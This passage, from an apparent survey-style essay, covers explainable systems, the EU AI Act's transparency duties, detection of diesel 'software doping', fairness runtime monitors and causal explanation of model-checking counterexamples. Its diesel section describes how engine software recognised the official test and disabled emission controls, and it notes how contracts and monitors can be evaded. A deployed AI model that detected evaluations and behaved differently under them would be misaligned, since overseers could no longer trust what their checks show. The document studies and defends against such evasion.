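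In the monitoring phase, the software records the car's lane and the controller's answer. In the analysis phase, it decides whether anyone needs an explanation. A simple rule is enough here, because an explanation is always needed when a car in this lane has to stop. In other cases, a driver's question or unusual behaviour could trigger the explanation.

In the build phase, the software looks for causes in an *explanation model*, which links events to the system's reactions. It finds that another car is coming through from the other side and that an emergency vehicle has registered behind it. This result is an explication in an internal format. In the last phase, the software turns it into an explanation using a model of what the recipient knows and prefers. The driver might get a sentence, and an engineer more detail. If the driver asks a follow-up question, the loop starts again.

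Blumreiter and colleagues consider the build phase the hardest and sketch two ways to do it. Engineers can draw a tree of possible causes by hand and attach a condition and a sentence to each. This is easy to add to an existing system because the software only reads the system's variables, but it covers only situations the engineers foresaw. The alternative is a set of executable rules, such as "refuse entry while cars are coming through from the other side", each with its reason attached. The software can run these rules forward to answer questions about what would happen next.

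Engineers can use the same rules to control the system and to explain it. This removes a source of error, since a separate explanation model can go out of date when someone updates the control software. But a programmer can still attach the wrong reason to a rule.

Later work, surveyed in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), added causal diagrams and a *digital twin*, a software copy of the system that runs alongside it. None of these methods explains what happens inside a learned component. If a neural network detects people for the side assistant, the explanation model can show that a person was detected, but not why the network classified a particular shape as a person.

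### Correct but useless, useful but false

The truck's requirement calls for two tests of the symbols, one against the log and one with drivers, because an explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Schwammberger's *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* calls an explanation *correct* if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. An explanation is *good* if it stems from a correct one and measurably helps a particular group to understand.

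The log of traffic messages is correct but useless to the driver, and a short, clear explanation can also be correct but mislead her. Suppose the only explanation she gets at the roadworks is "Another car is coming through". This is true, but she will expect to go once that car has passed. When she still has to wait for the emergency vehicle, she may be worse prepared than if she had been told nothing. Either vehicle alone is enough to stop her, so a counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested would have to remove both.

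A false explanation can also be useful. A cheaper version of the side assistant might have only the "person detected" symbol and show it even when the real cause is dirt. The driver slows down and checks her mirror, which is the right thing to do, so a test that measured only her driving would pass the display. But she won't clean the sensor, and if she repeatedly finds no one there, she may stop believing the symbol. Some explanation software allows this kind of error by design. Blumreiter and colleagues describe *rationalisations*, which give the reasons a human might give in a similar situation and need not match how the system decided.

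The two tests in the requirement also miss false detections. If the network mistakes a signpost for a cyclist, the symbol agrees with the log and is faithful to what the system computed, but there is nobody beside the truck. The manufacturer needs a separate requirement for detection accuracy.

In August 2026, Leue and colleagues proposed making both properties part of what "explanation" means. They began with a looser definition, in which an explanation is information that contributes to a representative person's understanding, in a given context and for a given goal. They also allowed one system to explain another, and distinguished explanations given before, during and after the event. From this and earlier work they derived nine requirements for self-explainable systems:

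- The system has the means to produce explanations, and models of itself, its context and the recipient to draw on.
- The recipient can understand the explanation, in both its presentation and its content.
- The explanation is correct and good in Schwammberger's sense.
- The system can adapt the explanation's timing and its scope, from a single event to general behaviour.

After working through two imagined traffic scenarios, Leue and colleagues tightened the definition of an explanation to "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding. This rules out falsehoods that happen to help. But the requirement is very strict for systems with learned parts. Nobody has a provably correct model of everything that can appear beside a truck, and they concede that models of the context always idealise. Taken literally, the definition would mean that almost nothing the side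 assistant displays counts as an explanation. It seems more practical to make correctness a requirement that a system can fail than to make it part of the definition.

### What eight experts made of the Act

Like the engineers at Daimler Truck, other practitioners have struggled with the legal terms. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) approached 50 experts and interviewed eight, from legal, compliance and technical roles in Europe, between December 2024 and March 2025. The experts broadly agreed that an explanation must suit its recipient, and one considered common tools such as SHAP too technical for most end users. They complained that the AI Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and that few companies have people who can use the available methods properly.

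Several feared that companies would give superficial explanations just to comply. To prevent this, they suggested sector-specific rules and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out a system under an authority's supervision.

These answers should be read with some caution, because the interviewees included a consultant, an account executive for AI products and the head of an AI training company, who all have a commercial interest in companies needing help. The interview guide also described Article 13 to participants as requiring a system's operation and outputs to be explainable to "relevant stakeholders". The article itself is narrower, requiring that deployers be able to interpret the output. Anyone who relied on the guide's summary would have looked for guidance on a broader duty and found the Act vaguer than it is.

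Vague wording, which Hermanns defended, at least lets a regulator reject a poor explanation that no one foresaw when drafting the rules. A precise duty tells engineers in advance what to build, but a manufacturer can comply with that too without providing good explanations. For example, it could meet the truck's requirement by staging 200 easy warnings in good weather.

### Conflicts with speed, security and privacy

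Two of the experts added that interpretability reduces accuracy, though Dhaini and colleagues report no measurements. This trade-off applies mainly when engineers replace a complex model with a simpler one. A separate explanation layer, as in MAB-EX, does not affect the detector's accuracy, but its explanations may stop matching the detector's behaviour over time.

Chazette and colleagues list 57 qualities that explainability can affect. Explanations take computing time and memory, which matters in a system that has to react immediately. They can distract users at critical moments, give attackers useful information, and expose personal data or trade secrets. Explainability can both help and harm many of these qualities. Explanations make software easier to maintain by helping developers find faults, but the code that produces them also has to be maintained.

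Engineers have to see such conflicts before they can settle them, and Köhl and colleagues proposed softgoal graphs for this purpose, according to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). In the truck's graph, a detailed display would help the driver's understanding but harm her attention, while a symbol would help her understanding slightly less and harm her attention much less. The participants who used such graphs at Daimler Truck could reason about trade-offs with them, but found them complex and hard to manage without a stable picture of the system. Someone also has to rank the goals, because a graph does not determine which should take priority.

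For the side assistant, safety would presumably come first. The software would issue the warning before it starts on the symbol, and the 0.3-second limit leaves time for that. Specifying who each explanation is for reduces the security problem, because the driver does not need the detailed log and the manufacturer can restrict it to mechanics who identify themselves.

Privacy is harder to handle because video from the side of the truck would show an accident investigator whether the "person" was a cyclist or a signpost, but would also record passers-by who never agreed to it. The manufacturer could protect them by storing only the type and position of each detected object, but then the investigator couldn't check whether the detection was right. One compromise is to keep a few seconds of encrypted video around each emergency braking, but the requirement must then also specify who may decrypt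 it.

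## Diesel cars and a doctoral admissions score, checked from outside

The truck's manufacturer can compare the display with the system's log because it has the software. Buyers, regulators and the people a system assesses usually have to judge it from outside, by its inputs and outputs. This kind of check failed for years with diesel cars because the manufacturers knew exactly which inputs the regulators would try.

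### How the software recognised the test

A new car model must pass an emissions test before it can be sold in the European Union. A driver follows a prescribed speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. When the diesel scandal broke in 2015, the only profile in use was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which sets a speed for each of 1,180 seconds. The regulations also fixed the other conditions, including the temperature, and made them public so that independent laboratories could repeat the test.

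Engine software could use the same information to recognise the test. According to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, Volkswagen's software checked the time and the distance travelled, among other things. When these did not match the test, the software disabled some of the emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx). In a talk transcribed on Amara, a researcher who took apart the software of his own Volkswagen says he found this check under the name "acoustic function". Volkswagen had a reason to limit wear on the controls. According to a legal complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, the soot filter lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, but the standard required 120,000.

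Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, use the term *software doping* for secretly adding functions to software that work against the user's interest. The owner of a car does not own its software and, as the paper points out, the manufacturer's intellectual property rights prohibit attempts to take it apart, so the owner cannot simply read the code to check for such functions.

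Contag and colleagues did look inside the software, examining 926 versions for one Bosch engine controller and finding potential defeat devices in 406. They relied on internal documents that had leaked to car-tuning websites, and they could not be certain the documents were genuine. Their tool also searched for a device they already knew about. A regulator can hardly base its inspections on leaked documents and searches for known devices.

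### A contract about nearby drives

Biewer and colleagues, who include Hermanns, need only the inputs and outputs. Their idea is that a car which is clean on the official drive should be about as clean on a drive that is almost the same. They state this as a *contract* with five parts:

- StdIn is the set of standard inputs, here the speed profile of the NEDC.
- d_In measures the distance between two inputs, here the difference in speed at the same second.
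- d_Out measures the distance between two outputs, here the difference in NOx per kilometre.
- κi is the largest distance from a standard input at which the contract still applies.
- κo is the largest difference in output that the contract then allows.

Take a standard input i with output o, and any other input i′ with output o′. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way is *robustly clean* if, at every time k:

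if d_In(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κi for all j ≤ k, then d_Out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κo.

With κi set at 15 km/h, the contract still applies if a driver is sometimes 10 km/h too fast. Once she deviates from the profile by 16 km/h, the contract no longer restricts the car for the rest of the drive.

If the same drive can produce different outputs, the definition sets two conditions for a nearby drive. Every output the system produces must be close enough to at least one standard output, and the system must still be able to come close to each standard output. Tests can never confirm the second condition, because each test shows one run and the condition concerns every run the system could produce. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) could therefore prove that a robustly clean system passes every test derived from the contract, but not that a system which passes them all is robustly clean.

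Software that looks for the exact test profile would break this contract. A manufacturer who knows the contract could still comply by keeping the exhaust cleaning on within 15 km/h of the profile and switching it off otherwise. More standard drives would make this harder. The EU has since replaced the NEDC with a more realistic cycle, which is still a single profile, and added tests on public roads.

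### Searching for a dirty drive

Even counting only whole kilometres per hour, a driver has up to 31 permitted speeds in each second, so nobody can try every drive the contract covers. Checking them all at once with a verifier would require a description of the software. Biewer and colleagues instead use *probabilistic falsification*, a random search guided by how close each attempt comes to a violation. The measure of closeness is a *robustness value*, which for the cars is κo minus the difference between the two NOx figures. A negative value means the drive violates the contract.

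The search works as follows:

1. It starts from a drive that the contract covers and computes the robustness value.
2. It changes the drive slightly at random and computes the value again.
3. If the value has fallen, it continues from the new drive. If the value has risen by r, it continues from the new drive with probability e^(−βr), and otherwise goes back to the old one.
4. It stops when the value is negative or after 3,000 rounds, and returns the drive with the lowest value.

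The number β controls how readily the search accepts a setback. If β is 0.1, the search has a 61 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the value by 5 mg/km. If it never accepted setbacks, it could get stuck on a drive that no small change makes dirtier, even though a quite different drive would violate the contract.

Driving 3,000 rounds on a dynamometer would take about 980 hours. Rental companies usually forbid such tests, and nobody can simply trust a manufacturer's simulation. So the researchers built their own predictor from ordinary road trips, recording speed, acceleration and NOx every second. For each second of a proposed drive, the predictor averages the NOx from all recorded seconds with a speed within 2 km/h and an acceleration within 2 m/s² of the proposed values.

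### Two Audis

Biewer and colleagues tried the search on an Audi A6 Avant diesel registered in June 2020 and on its 2021 successor. They set κi to 15 km/h to allow for driving mistakes. They set κo to the difference between the legal laboratory limit of 80 mg/km and the road limit, which is 168 mg/km for the older car and 120 mg/km for the newer one.

| NOx in mg/km | Car from 2020 | Car from 2021 |
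|---|---|---|
| Predicted for the NEDC | 86 | 9 |
| Permitted increase κo | 88 | 40 |
| Resulting limit | 174 | 49 |
| Prediction for the drive found | 182 | 11 |
| Robustness value | −8 | 38 |

The paper lists the older car's limit as 172, but its other figures give 174. The search found a violation for the older car but none for the newer one, even after 100 runs.

All of these NOx figures are predictions. Nobody has yet driven the two cycles with the real cars, and the researchers leave that to future work. The predictor is also crude, because its margin of 2 m/s² treats pulling away, cruising and gentle braking as the same. A car that reaches 50 km/h in 14 seconds, for example, accelerates at only 1 m/s².

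More seriously, the predictor could miss the kind of cheating that started the scandal. It doesn't use the time and distance since the start of the drive, which Volkswagen's software used, and all its data come from the road. If a car cleaned its exhaust only during the official test, the predicted emissions for the official cycle would also be high, and the comparison could show no difference. The predictor should be used to help choose which drives are worth the cost of a dynamometer test.

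The verdict also depends on κo. For dynamometer tests with a Nissan van in November 2020, *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) used a contract with a κo of 180 mg/km. The older Audi's predicted increase of 96 mg/km would be within that limit. Even a violation confirmed on the dynamometer would not prove intent, because engines without cheating software also emit more NOx when driven harder. But the regulator would have a specific drive that anyone can repeat, and could ask the manufacturer to explain the difference.

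### From drives to applicants

Biewer and colleagues then apply the method to an imaginary university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme. The scoring system, P, uses the ranking of the applicant's last university, their average grade and their mark in a subject test. An employee, Unica, oversees the system and rejects applicants who score below a threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the score. With 4,096 applicants, she can hardly check every case by hand.

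People have no equivalent of the NEDC, so each actual applicant takes the place of the standard input. One fixed threshold would not suit them either, since a larger difference between two applicants can justify a larger difference in score. *Func-cleanness* therefore replaces κi and κo with a function f, which turns the distance between two inputs into a limit on the distance between their outputs:

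d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

This must hold for every actual applicant i and every possible input i′. It is a form of *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

An earlier definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues limited the difference between two scores to a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs, f(d) = L × d. In an example from the paper's appendix, two job applicants are 0.0045 apart and their scores differ by 0.03, which Biewer and colleagues consider harmless. Permitting this difference requires an L of about 6.7. The limit for two applicants whose data differ by only 0.031 is then 0.21, so the definition also permits a changed version of the system that scores them 0.18 apart. A function that is steep for tiny distances and flatter for larger ones permits the first difference in scores but not the second.

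### What the monitor does for one applicant

The university cannot wait for a yearly audit, because Unica has to decide on each applicant now. The paper therefore turns the search into a runtime monitor, which runs each time P scores someone:

1. It makes a synthetic applicant, at first an exact copy of the real one.
2. It changes the copy's data slightly and runs P on the result.
3. It computes the *fairness score*, which is the limit f(d_In) minus the actual difference between the two scores. A negative result is a violation.
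4. It repeats this until the time runs out, accepting and rejecting changes by the same rule as in the search for drives, and keeps the synthetic applicant with the lowest fairness score.
5. It divides that fairness score by the limit and shows Unica the result, with P's score for the real applicant, the synthetic applicant's data and P's score for them.

If the monitor compared real applicants with each other instead, it would detect unfair treatment only when another applicant suitable for comparison happened to apply.

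Suppose, for illustration, that the university converts all three inputs to a scale from 0 to 1, defines the distance d between two applicants as the average of the three differences, and sets the limit f(d) = 2d. It rejects anyone who scores below 0.60. An applicant with 58 out of 100 marks in the test scores 0.45. The monitor finds a synthetic applicant with the same university and grades but 73 marks, who scores 0.67. The test marks differ by 0.15, so the distance is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. The scores differ by 0.22, so the fairness score is 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12. Dividing this by the limit gives −1.2, and the monitor flags the pair.

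Unica now knows that 15 more marks would have taken this applicant from rejection to a comfortable pass, and that the contract allows less than half that difference in score. She still does not know why the marks change P's score so much. The jump may be justified if the university has announced a pass mark of 70. Otherwise, P may have learned an accidental pattern from old admissions data. The monitor cannot distinguish these cases because the contract cannot express whether unequal treatment has a good reason.

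In the paper's scenario, the monitor flags three of the 4,096 applicants. The first, Alexa, would be rejected, but a synthetic applicant from the university one place lower in the ranking would go through. Unica finds out that mainly people of colour attend Alexa's university, unlike the other one. The second, John, has an average score, although his test mark is only 13 per cent. His synthetic counterpart scores much lower, so Unica decides that P scored John too high and rejects him. The third, Eugene, has a score that looks too high, but he would have gone through anyway. The warning is the same in all three cases, and Unica needs to know about universities and grades to respond properly.

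### Where the monitor can fail

Someone has to choose the distances and f, and this choice largely determines what the monitor finds. If the university used the largest of the three differences instead of the average, the pair in the example would be 0.15 apart, the limit would rise to 0.30, and the monitor would not flag them. As with counterfactuals, the data do not determine how to measure distance, so a university that wants few warnings can choose a more lenient measure. Biewer and colleagues call the choice of contract an open research problem and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use.

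Instead of writing a formula, the university could ask people. In Bechavod's *Monotone Individual Fairness*, human auditors report pairs of people they think a system has treated unfairly, and a learning algorithm uses their combined reports. Any number of auditors can take part, and the university would have to decide how many must object before a case counts.

The monitor also doesn't check the input data. If a clerk types 58 instead of 85, or if the test puts some applicants at a disadvantage, the monitor will find nothing as long as P treats the resulting numbers consistently. Alexa's case came to light only because P scored two neighbouring universities so differently. If the scores had fallen gradually down the ranking, the monitor would have found nothing, even if most students of colour attended universities near the bottom.

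A negative fairness score proves a violation of the contract, but a positive one leaves the question undecided, because the monitor may have run out of time before finding a violation. Biewer and colleagues warn that overseers could mistake the absence of a counterexample for proof of fairness and trust the system too much.

The published algorithm makes this mistake easier. It searches for the smallest difference between limit and actual distance, starting with an exact copy of the applicant. Suppose that f(d) = 0.001 + 2d. The copy's fairness score and limit are both 0.001, so dividing one by the other gives 1, the best possible result. If the monitor then finds a synthetic applicant 0.05 away whose score differs by 0.095, the limit is 0.101 and the fairness score is 0.006. This is very nearly a violation, but because 0.006 is more than 0.001, Unica sees only the copy and its result of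 1. Dividing by the limit at every step, instead of once at the end, would avoid this.

How long the check takes and how much it costs depend on the system. If the monitor tried 3,000 synthetic applicants for each real one, it would run P about 12 million times. That would take a few hours if each run takes a thousandth of a second, but it could be expensive if a supplier charges for every query.

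Applicants could also exploit the results. The synthetic applicant shows which small change to the data leads to a better score, so Biewer and colleagues suggest restricting access to the monitor's output. But this information is a counterfactual, the kind of explanation the CJEU thought might be sufficient for CK. The university could withhold it from applicants until it has decided on admissions.

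Despite these weaknesses, the monitor gives the overseer a concrete reason to doubt a particular score, which helps with the Article 14 duties to detect anomalies and override the output. Biewer and colleagues also argue that the law requires such tools wherever effective oversight is impossible without them. They were writing about a draft of the AI Act and had not yet tried the monitor with real decision-makers.

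### Monitoring groups

A system can satisfy the contract for every individual and still disadvantage a group. If P deducted 0.03 points from everyone with a career break, the difference might stay within the limit for each applicant, but far more women than men would lose their places. Biewer and colleagues suggest logging the monitor's results and checking whether it flags some groups more often, but in this example the monitor would flag nobody.

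Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, compare groups directly. Their monitor reads a stream of events, such as applications and acceptances, and updates its estimates as each one arrives. The simplest property it checks is *demographic parity*, which limits the difference between two groups' acceptance rates to a chosen ε:

|P(accepted | group A) − P(accepted | group B)| ≤ ε

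Early on, the rates jump about. If the first woman to apply is rejected, the acceptance rate for women is zero. To prevent false alarms, the monitor adds a number of imaginary applicants, c, with an assumed acceptance rate p:

estimated rate = (accepted + c × p) / (applicants + c)

With c = 24 and p = 0.5, the estimate after that first rejection is 12/25, or 48 per cent. As real applications come in, the imaginary ones affect the estimate less.

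With ε at 0.1, the monitor raised the alarm continuously from about time point 85 for a simulated company that accepted half of the men and a fifth of the women. It raised no alarm for a company that accepted half of both. The number of alarms depends heavily on the settings, however. In simulated allocations of university seminar places with c at 80, a lottery set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates, but with c at 30 it set off only about six times as many. Gender plays no part in the lottery, so its alarms come from chance. An alarm means that results have been unequal so far, but not necessarily that the procedure is biased.

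The monitor also ran on real data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Baumeister and colleagues replayed the 2013 and 2014 records from Broward County, Florida, in chronological order. Because COMPAS makes predictions for two years ahead, the monitor could not count a wrong high-risk rating until two years after the screening. Once the first outcomes were in, it needed less than a month to establish the disparity. The researchers consider the initial wait minor for a tool that stays in use for a long time, but the tool could influence sentences during those two years.

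None of these alarms comes with a margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) adds one to a running estimate of bias. The method does not need the system's code, but it assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state. Some of the paper's monitors give an error bound that covers all points in time together, while others give a weaker bound for each point separately. Separate bounds are risky for an overseer who watches constantly and acts on the first alarm, because a check that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will eventually give a wrong result.

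The monitors are also getting easier to use. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that plots the estimates live and marks violations with red bars. The tool's specification language now includes probabilities, which shortens the part of the COMPAS specification about correct high-risk ratings from 30 lines to 13, so an auditor has less to read and fewer chances to overlook a mistake.

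They tried the tool on content moderation decisions in the Google Play Store from December 2025, which Google must report to a public EU database. Software alone made over 90 per cent of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80 per cent but rose to nearly 100 per cent at weekends. Perhaps the people who review German content work from Monday to Friday. The plots cannot confirm this, nor do they show whether the human reviewers or the software made better decisions, so an overseer could not tell from them which users are worse off.

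## A failed hardware check and the search for its cause

After a fairness monitor raises an alarm, someone still has to find the cause. Engineers who check computer chips have the same problem, even though they can see the complete design. They use a *model checker*, a verifier for systems that move from one state to the next, such as circuits and communication protocols. If the design can violate its specification, the model checker returns a *trace*, a table of each signal's value in each clock cycle. Traces can be very long, and most of their values may be unrelated to the failure.

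RuleBase, IBM's platform for verifying hardware, includes a tool that uses red dots to mark the values that matter to a failure. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes the method behind it. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the tool is for verification engineers who did not design the circuit. Before they report a fault to the designer, they have to find out which condition failed, and when.

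### Red dots on a trace

Suppose a circuit contains an arbiter, which decides when a component may use a shared memory. The component switches on the signal *request*, and the arbiter answers with *grant*. The specification is that every request receives a grant within three cycles. Engineers write this in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, where G means "in every cycle" and X means "in the next cycle":

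G (request → (X grant ∨ XX grant ∨ XXX grant))

The model checker finds this trace, in which 1 means on and 0 means off:

| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The request in cycle 1 gets its grant in cycle 3. The request in cycle 5 should get one by cycle 8 but doesn't. The four values in bold caused the violation, because changing any one of them would have prevented it. The other 14 values made no difference.

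The engineer now knows where to look, but not why the arbiter failed to answer. Beer and colleagues' method uses only the trace and the specification, not the design. It is therefore fast and works with any model checker, but someone still has to find the fault in the arbiter.

### When two causes hide each other

Lawyers call this way of finding causes the "but for" test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two events would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose another specification requires two error signals to stay off, and both come on in cycle 4. If the engineer switches off either signal in the trace, the other still violates the specification, so by this test neither caused the violation. The driver at the roadworks is a similar case, since either the other car or the emergency vehicle would have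 been enough to stop her.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing the test to take place under changed circumstances. In the version that Chockler sets out, an event X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a *contingency*, a set of other variables W with new values w, that makes the outcome depend on the event:
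   - (a) With the contingency in place, changing X from x to some other value prevents the outcome.
   - (b) With X left at x, the outcome still happens. This must hold under the whole contingency and under every part of it, even if variables on the path from the event to the outcome keep the values they actually had.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets condition 2.

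Under the contingency that the second error signal stays off, the first violates the specification on its own, and switching it off removes the violation. The same reasoning applies to the second signal, so both are causes.

Condition 2(b) prevents absurd results, such as counting the request in cycle 1 as a cause of the missed deadline. Without the condition, the engineer could remove the grant in cycle 3 and add one in cycle 6. The first request would then be the only one without an answer, so deleting it would remove the violation. The condition excludes this contingency because adding the grant in cycle 6 is enough to prevent the violation. Beer and colleagues' simplified definition omits this condition and, taken literally, would mark the request in cycle 1 as a cause.

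Chockler also gives a well-known example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Most people say that only Suzy broke the bottle, but both throws are causes in a model that contains only the throws and the bottle. If the model also includes whose rock hit, condition 2(b) excludes Billy's throw. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle stays whole. Which events count as causes therefore depends partly on what the modeller included.

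Finding the exact causes on a single trace is *NP-complete*, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The simplest method tries every set of changes. The trace above has 18 values and about 262,000 such sets, but a trace with 50 values has more than a million billion. Because the engineer is waiting for an answer, the tool uses an approximation whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the specification. Chockler, one of the tool's developers, reports that it finds the exact causes in all but contrived examples, but this is not an independent assessment.

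### Measuring responsibility

A cause can be decisive or nearly irrelevant. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes in the smallest contingency that makes the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins a vote by 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each majority vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each majority voter's responsibility is 1. In the circuit, each of the two error signals has a responsibility of 1/2. The four values behind the missed deadline each have a responsibility of 1, so the measure doesn't help the engineer choose among them.

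Other researchers use the *Shapley value*, which game theorists developed to divide a joint profit fairly. Researchers also apply it to the inputs of machine learning models. For responsibility, imagine that the people or components involved join a group one after another, in random order. At some point the group becomes able to prevent the outcome. The Shapley value of a member is the probability that her arrival makes the difference. If v(C) is 1 when group C can prevent the outcome and 0 when it cannot, the value for member a among n members is:

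Sh(a) = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {a}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all groups C that do not include a.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, give the example of a train that must not reach a closed platform. Alice can steer it to the free platform with her switches alone, while Bob and Charlie can only do so together. The three can join the group in six orders. Alice makes the difference in the four orders where she joins first or second. When she joins last, Bob and Charlie have already succeeded without her, and whichever of them joined second made the difference. Alice's share of the responsibility is therefore 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.

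The two measures can differ considerably:

| Case | 1/(k + 1) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each majority voter at 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Alice | 1 | 2/3 |
| Bob or Charlie | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The first measure shows how close someone came to deciding the outcome alone. The second divides the responsibility among everyone, so the values for each outcome add up to 1. It also accounts for how many groups a member could have tipped. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, criticise the first measure for ignoring this number, because it gives more responsibility to a state that matters to a single group of three than to one that matters to hundreds of groups of four.

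Neither number means much on its own. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) suggest that such values may only be useful for ranking events. They also show that the choice of measure can change whether someone counts as responsible. Billy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 0, but one Shapley-based measure gives him and Suzy 1/2 each. They see some reason to prefer the equal split, because both children did the same thing with the same information.

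### Responsibility over all runs or for one run

A designer may want to know which component has the most power to prevent failures in general. *Forward responsibility* measures this over every run the system could take, as in the train example. An investigator starts from one run that went wrong and uses *backward responsibility* to divide the responsibility for that run.

To calculate the Shapley values, a program picks a group of components and lets them act freely. Whenever the system is in a state that occurred on the failed run, all other components must repeat what they did in that state. The program then checks whether the group could have prevented the failure. It repeats this for every group and computes the values from the results.

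The other components may also reach states that did not occur on the failed run, and the program has to assume how they behave there. The *pessimistic* version assumes they try to cause the failure, and the *optimistic* version assumes they try to prevent it. In another example from the 2024 paper, Rebeca fits a window with normal glass instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada throws a rock and breaks it. Rebeca's responsibility is 2/3 and Ada's is 1/6. Julia, who could have thrown a rock but did not break the window, also gets 1/6, because she might have thrown hers if Ada had not. In the optimistic version, someone who never acts on the failed run gets no responsibility. An investigator who sees only the final numbers could easily accuse the wrong person.

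The researchers also tried the method on a protocol that sends a message in several parts over an unreliable channel. In the failed run, the first part kept getting lost until the sender gave up. When they grouped the system's states by what the sender was doing, "waiting for an acknowledgement" received 2/3 of the responsibility. This was odd because the sender makes no choices while it waits. When they also took into account what the channel was doing, all of the responsibility moved to the moments when the channel begins a transmission, which is where it can lose the message. The first result was misleading because it attributed the channel's behaviour to the sender. They noticed this because they already knew how the protocol worked.

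Small details of the model can have an even larger effect. In a model of three generals who coordinate an attack, an auxiliary scheduler decides who acts next. The scheduler received all of the responsibility when the generals chose and sent their messages in a single step, but only 8 per cent when the researchers split choosing and sending into two steps.

In the pessimistic version, deciding whether a component has any responsibility is NP-complete. Computing the exact value is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain logical puzzles. In practice, computation time grows exponentially with the number of components but only linearly with the number of states. With seven components, the researchers could analyse systems with up to 500,000 states.

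### Failures without a deadline

The arbiter's deadline is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, here in cycle 8. If the specification required only that every request eventually receive a grant, no finite trace could violate it, because the grant could still come later. The counterexample would have to be an endless loop, such as one where the arbiter keeps serving two other components and never returns to the third.

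Baier, Klatt and colleagues extended backward responsibility to such failures. They consider *reachability* properties, which require something to happen at least once, and *Büchi* properties, which require it to happen again and again. In the optimistic version, a program can compute responsibility values for reachability properties in polynomial time, which usually remains manageable as systems grow. For Büchi properties, it can at least determine in polynomial time which states have any responsibility. The pessimistic version is as hard for both kinds of property as it is for safety properties.

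They also found a way to handle larger systems if few of their states matter. Their program starts with all states in one block and tests which blocks make a difference. It splits only those blocks, and stops when each block that makes a difference contains a single state. They compared this with testing every group directly, and stopped each attempt after 60 seconds. In the table, a unit is a state, or group of states, that could be responsible:

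| Model | States | Units | Responsible units | Direct method | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial model with one critical state | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.7 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23 s |
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 26 s | 7.7 s |
| Philosophers sharing forks | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Stress test | 41 | 39 | 21 | over 60 s | over 60 s |

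The program's running time depends much less on the size of the system than on the number of units that share the responsibility. It needed less than two seconds for a model with almost a million states, but could not finish one with 41 states. This is not too serious for an investigator, because a list of 21 responsible states would hardly explain the failure anyway.

Other recent work looks for causes that are spread over time. *TempoBench* (2025) describes the task of finding the smallest set of inputs on a trace that were necessary for a later effect. For example, a music app's controller issues a play command at a certain step. Anyone who knows the controller's rules can follow it from state to state and see the command appear, but this doesn't tell them which earlier inputs the command depended on. The benchmark's subtitle calls such reasoning without causal attribution "just simulation".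 *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) and *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) study the theory behind such questions.

### Certificates that do not explain

When a design passes, the engineer has no trace to study. The model checker may return a certificate, but in their 2021 survey, Baier and colleagues argue that neither certificates nor counterexamples convey much understanding. Certificates and counterexamples show, with a justification, *that* a system meets or violates its specification. To understand *why*, people also need to know what causes the system's behaviour.

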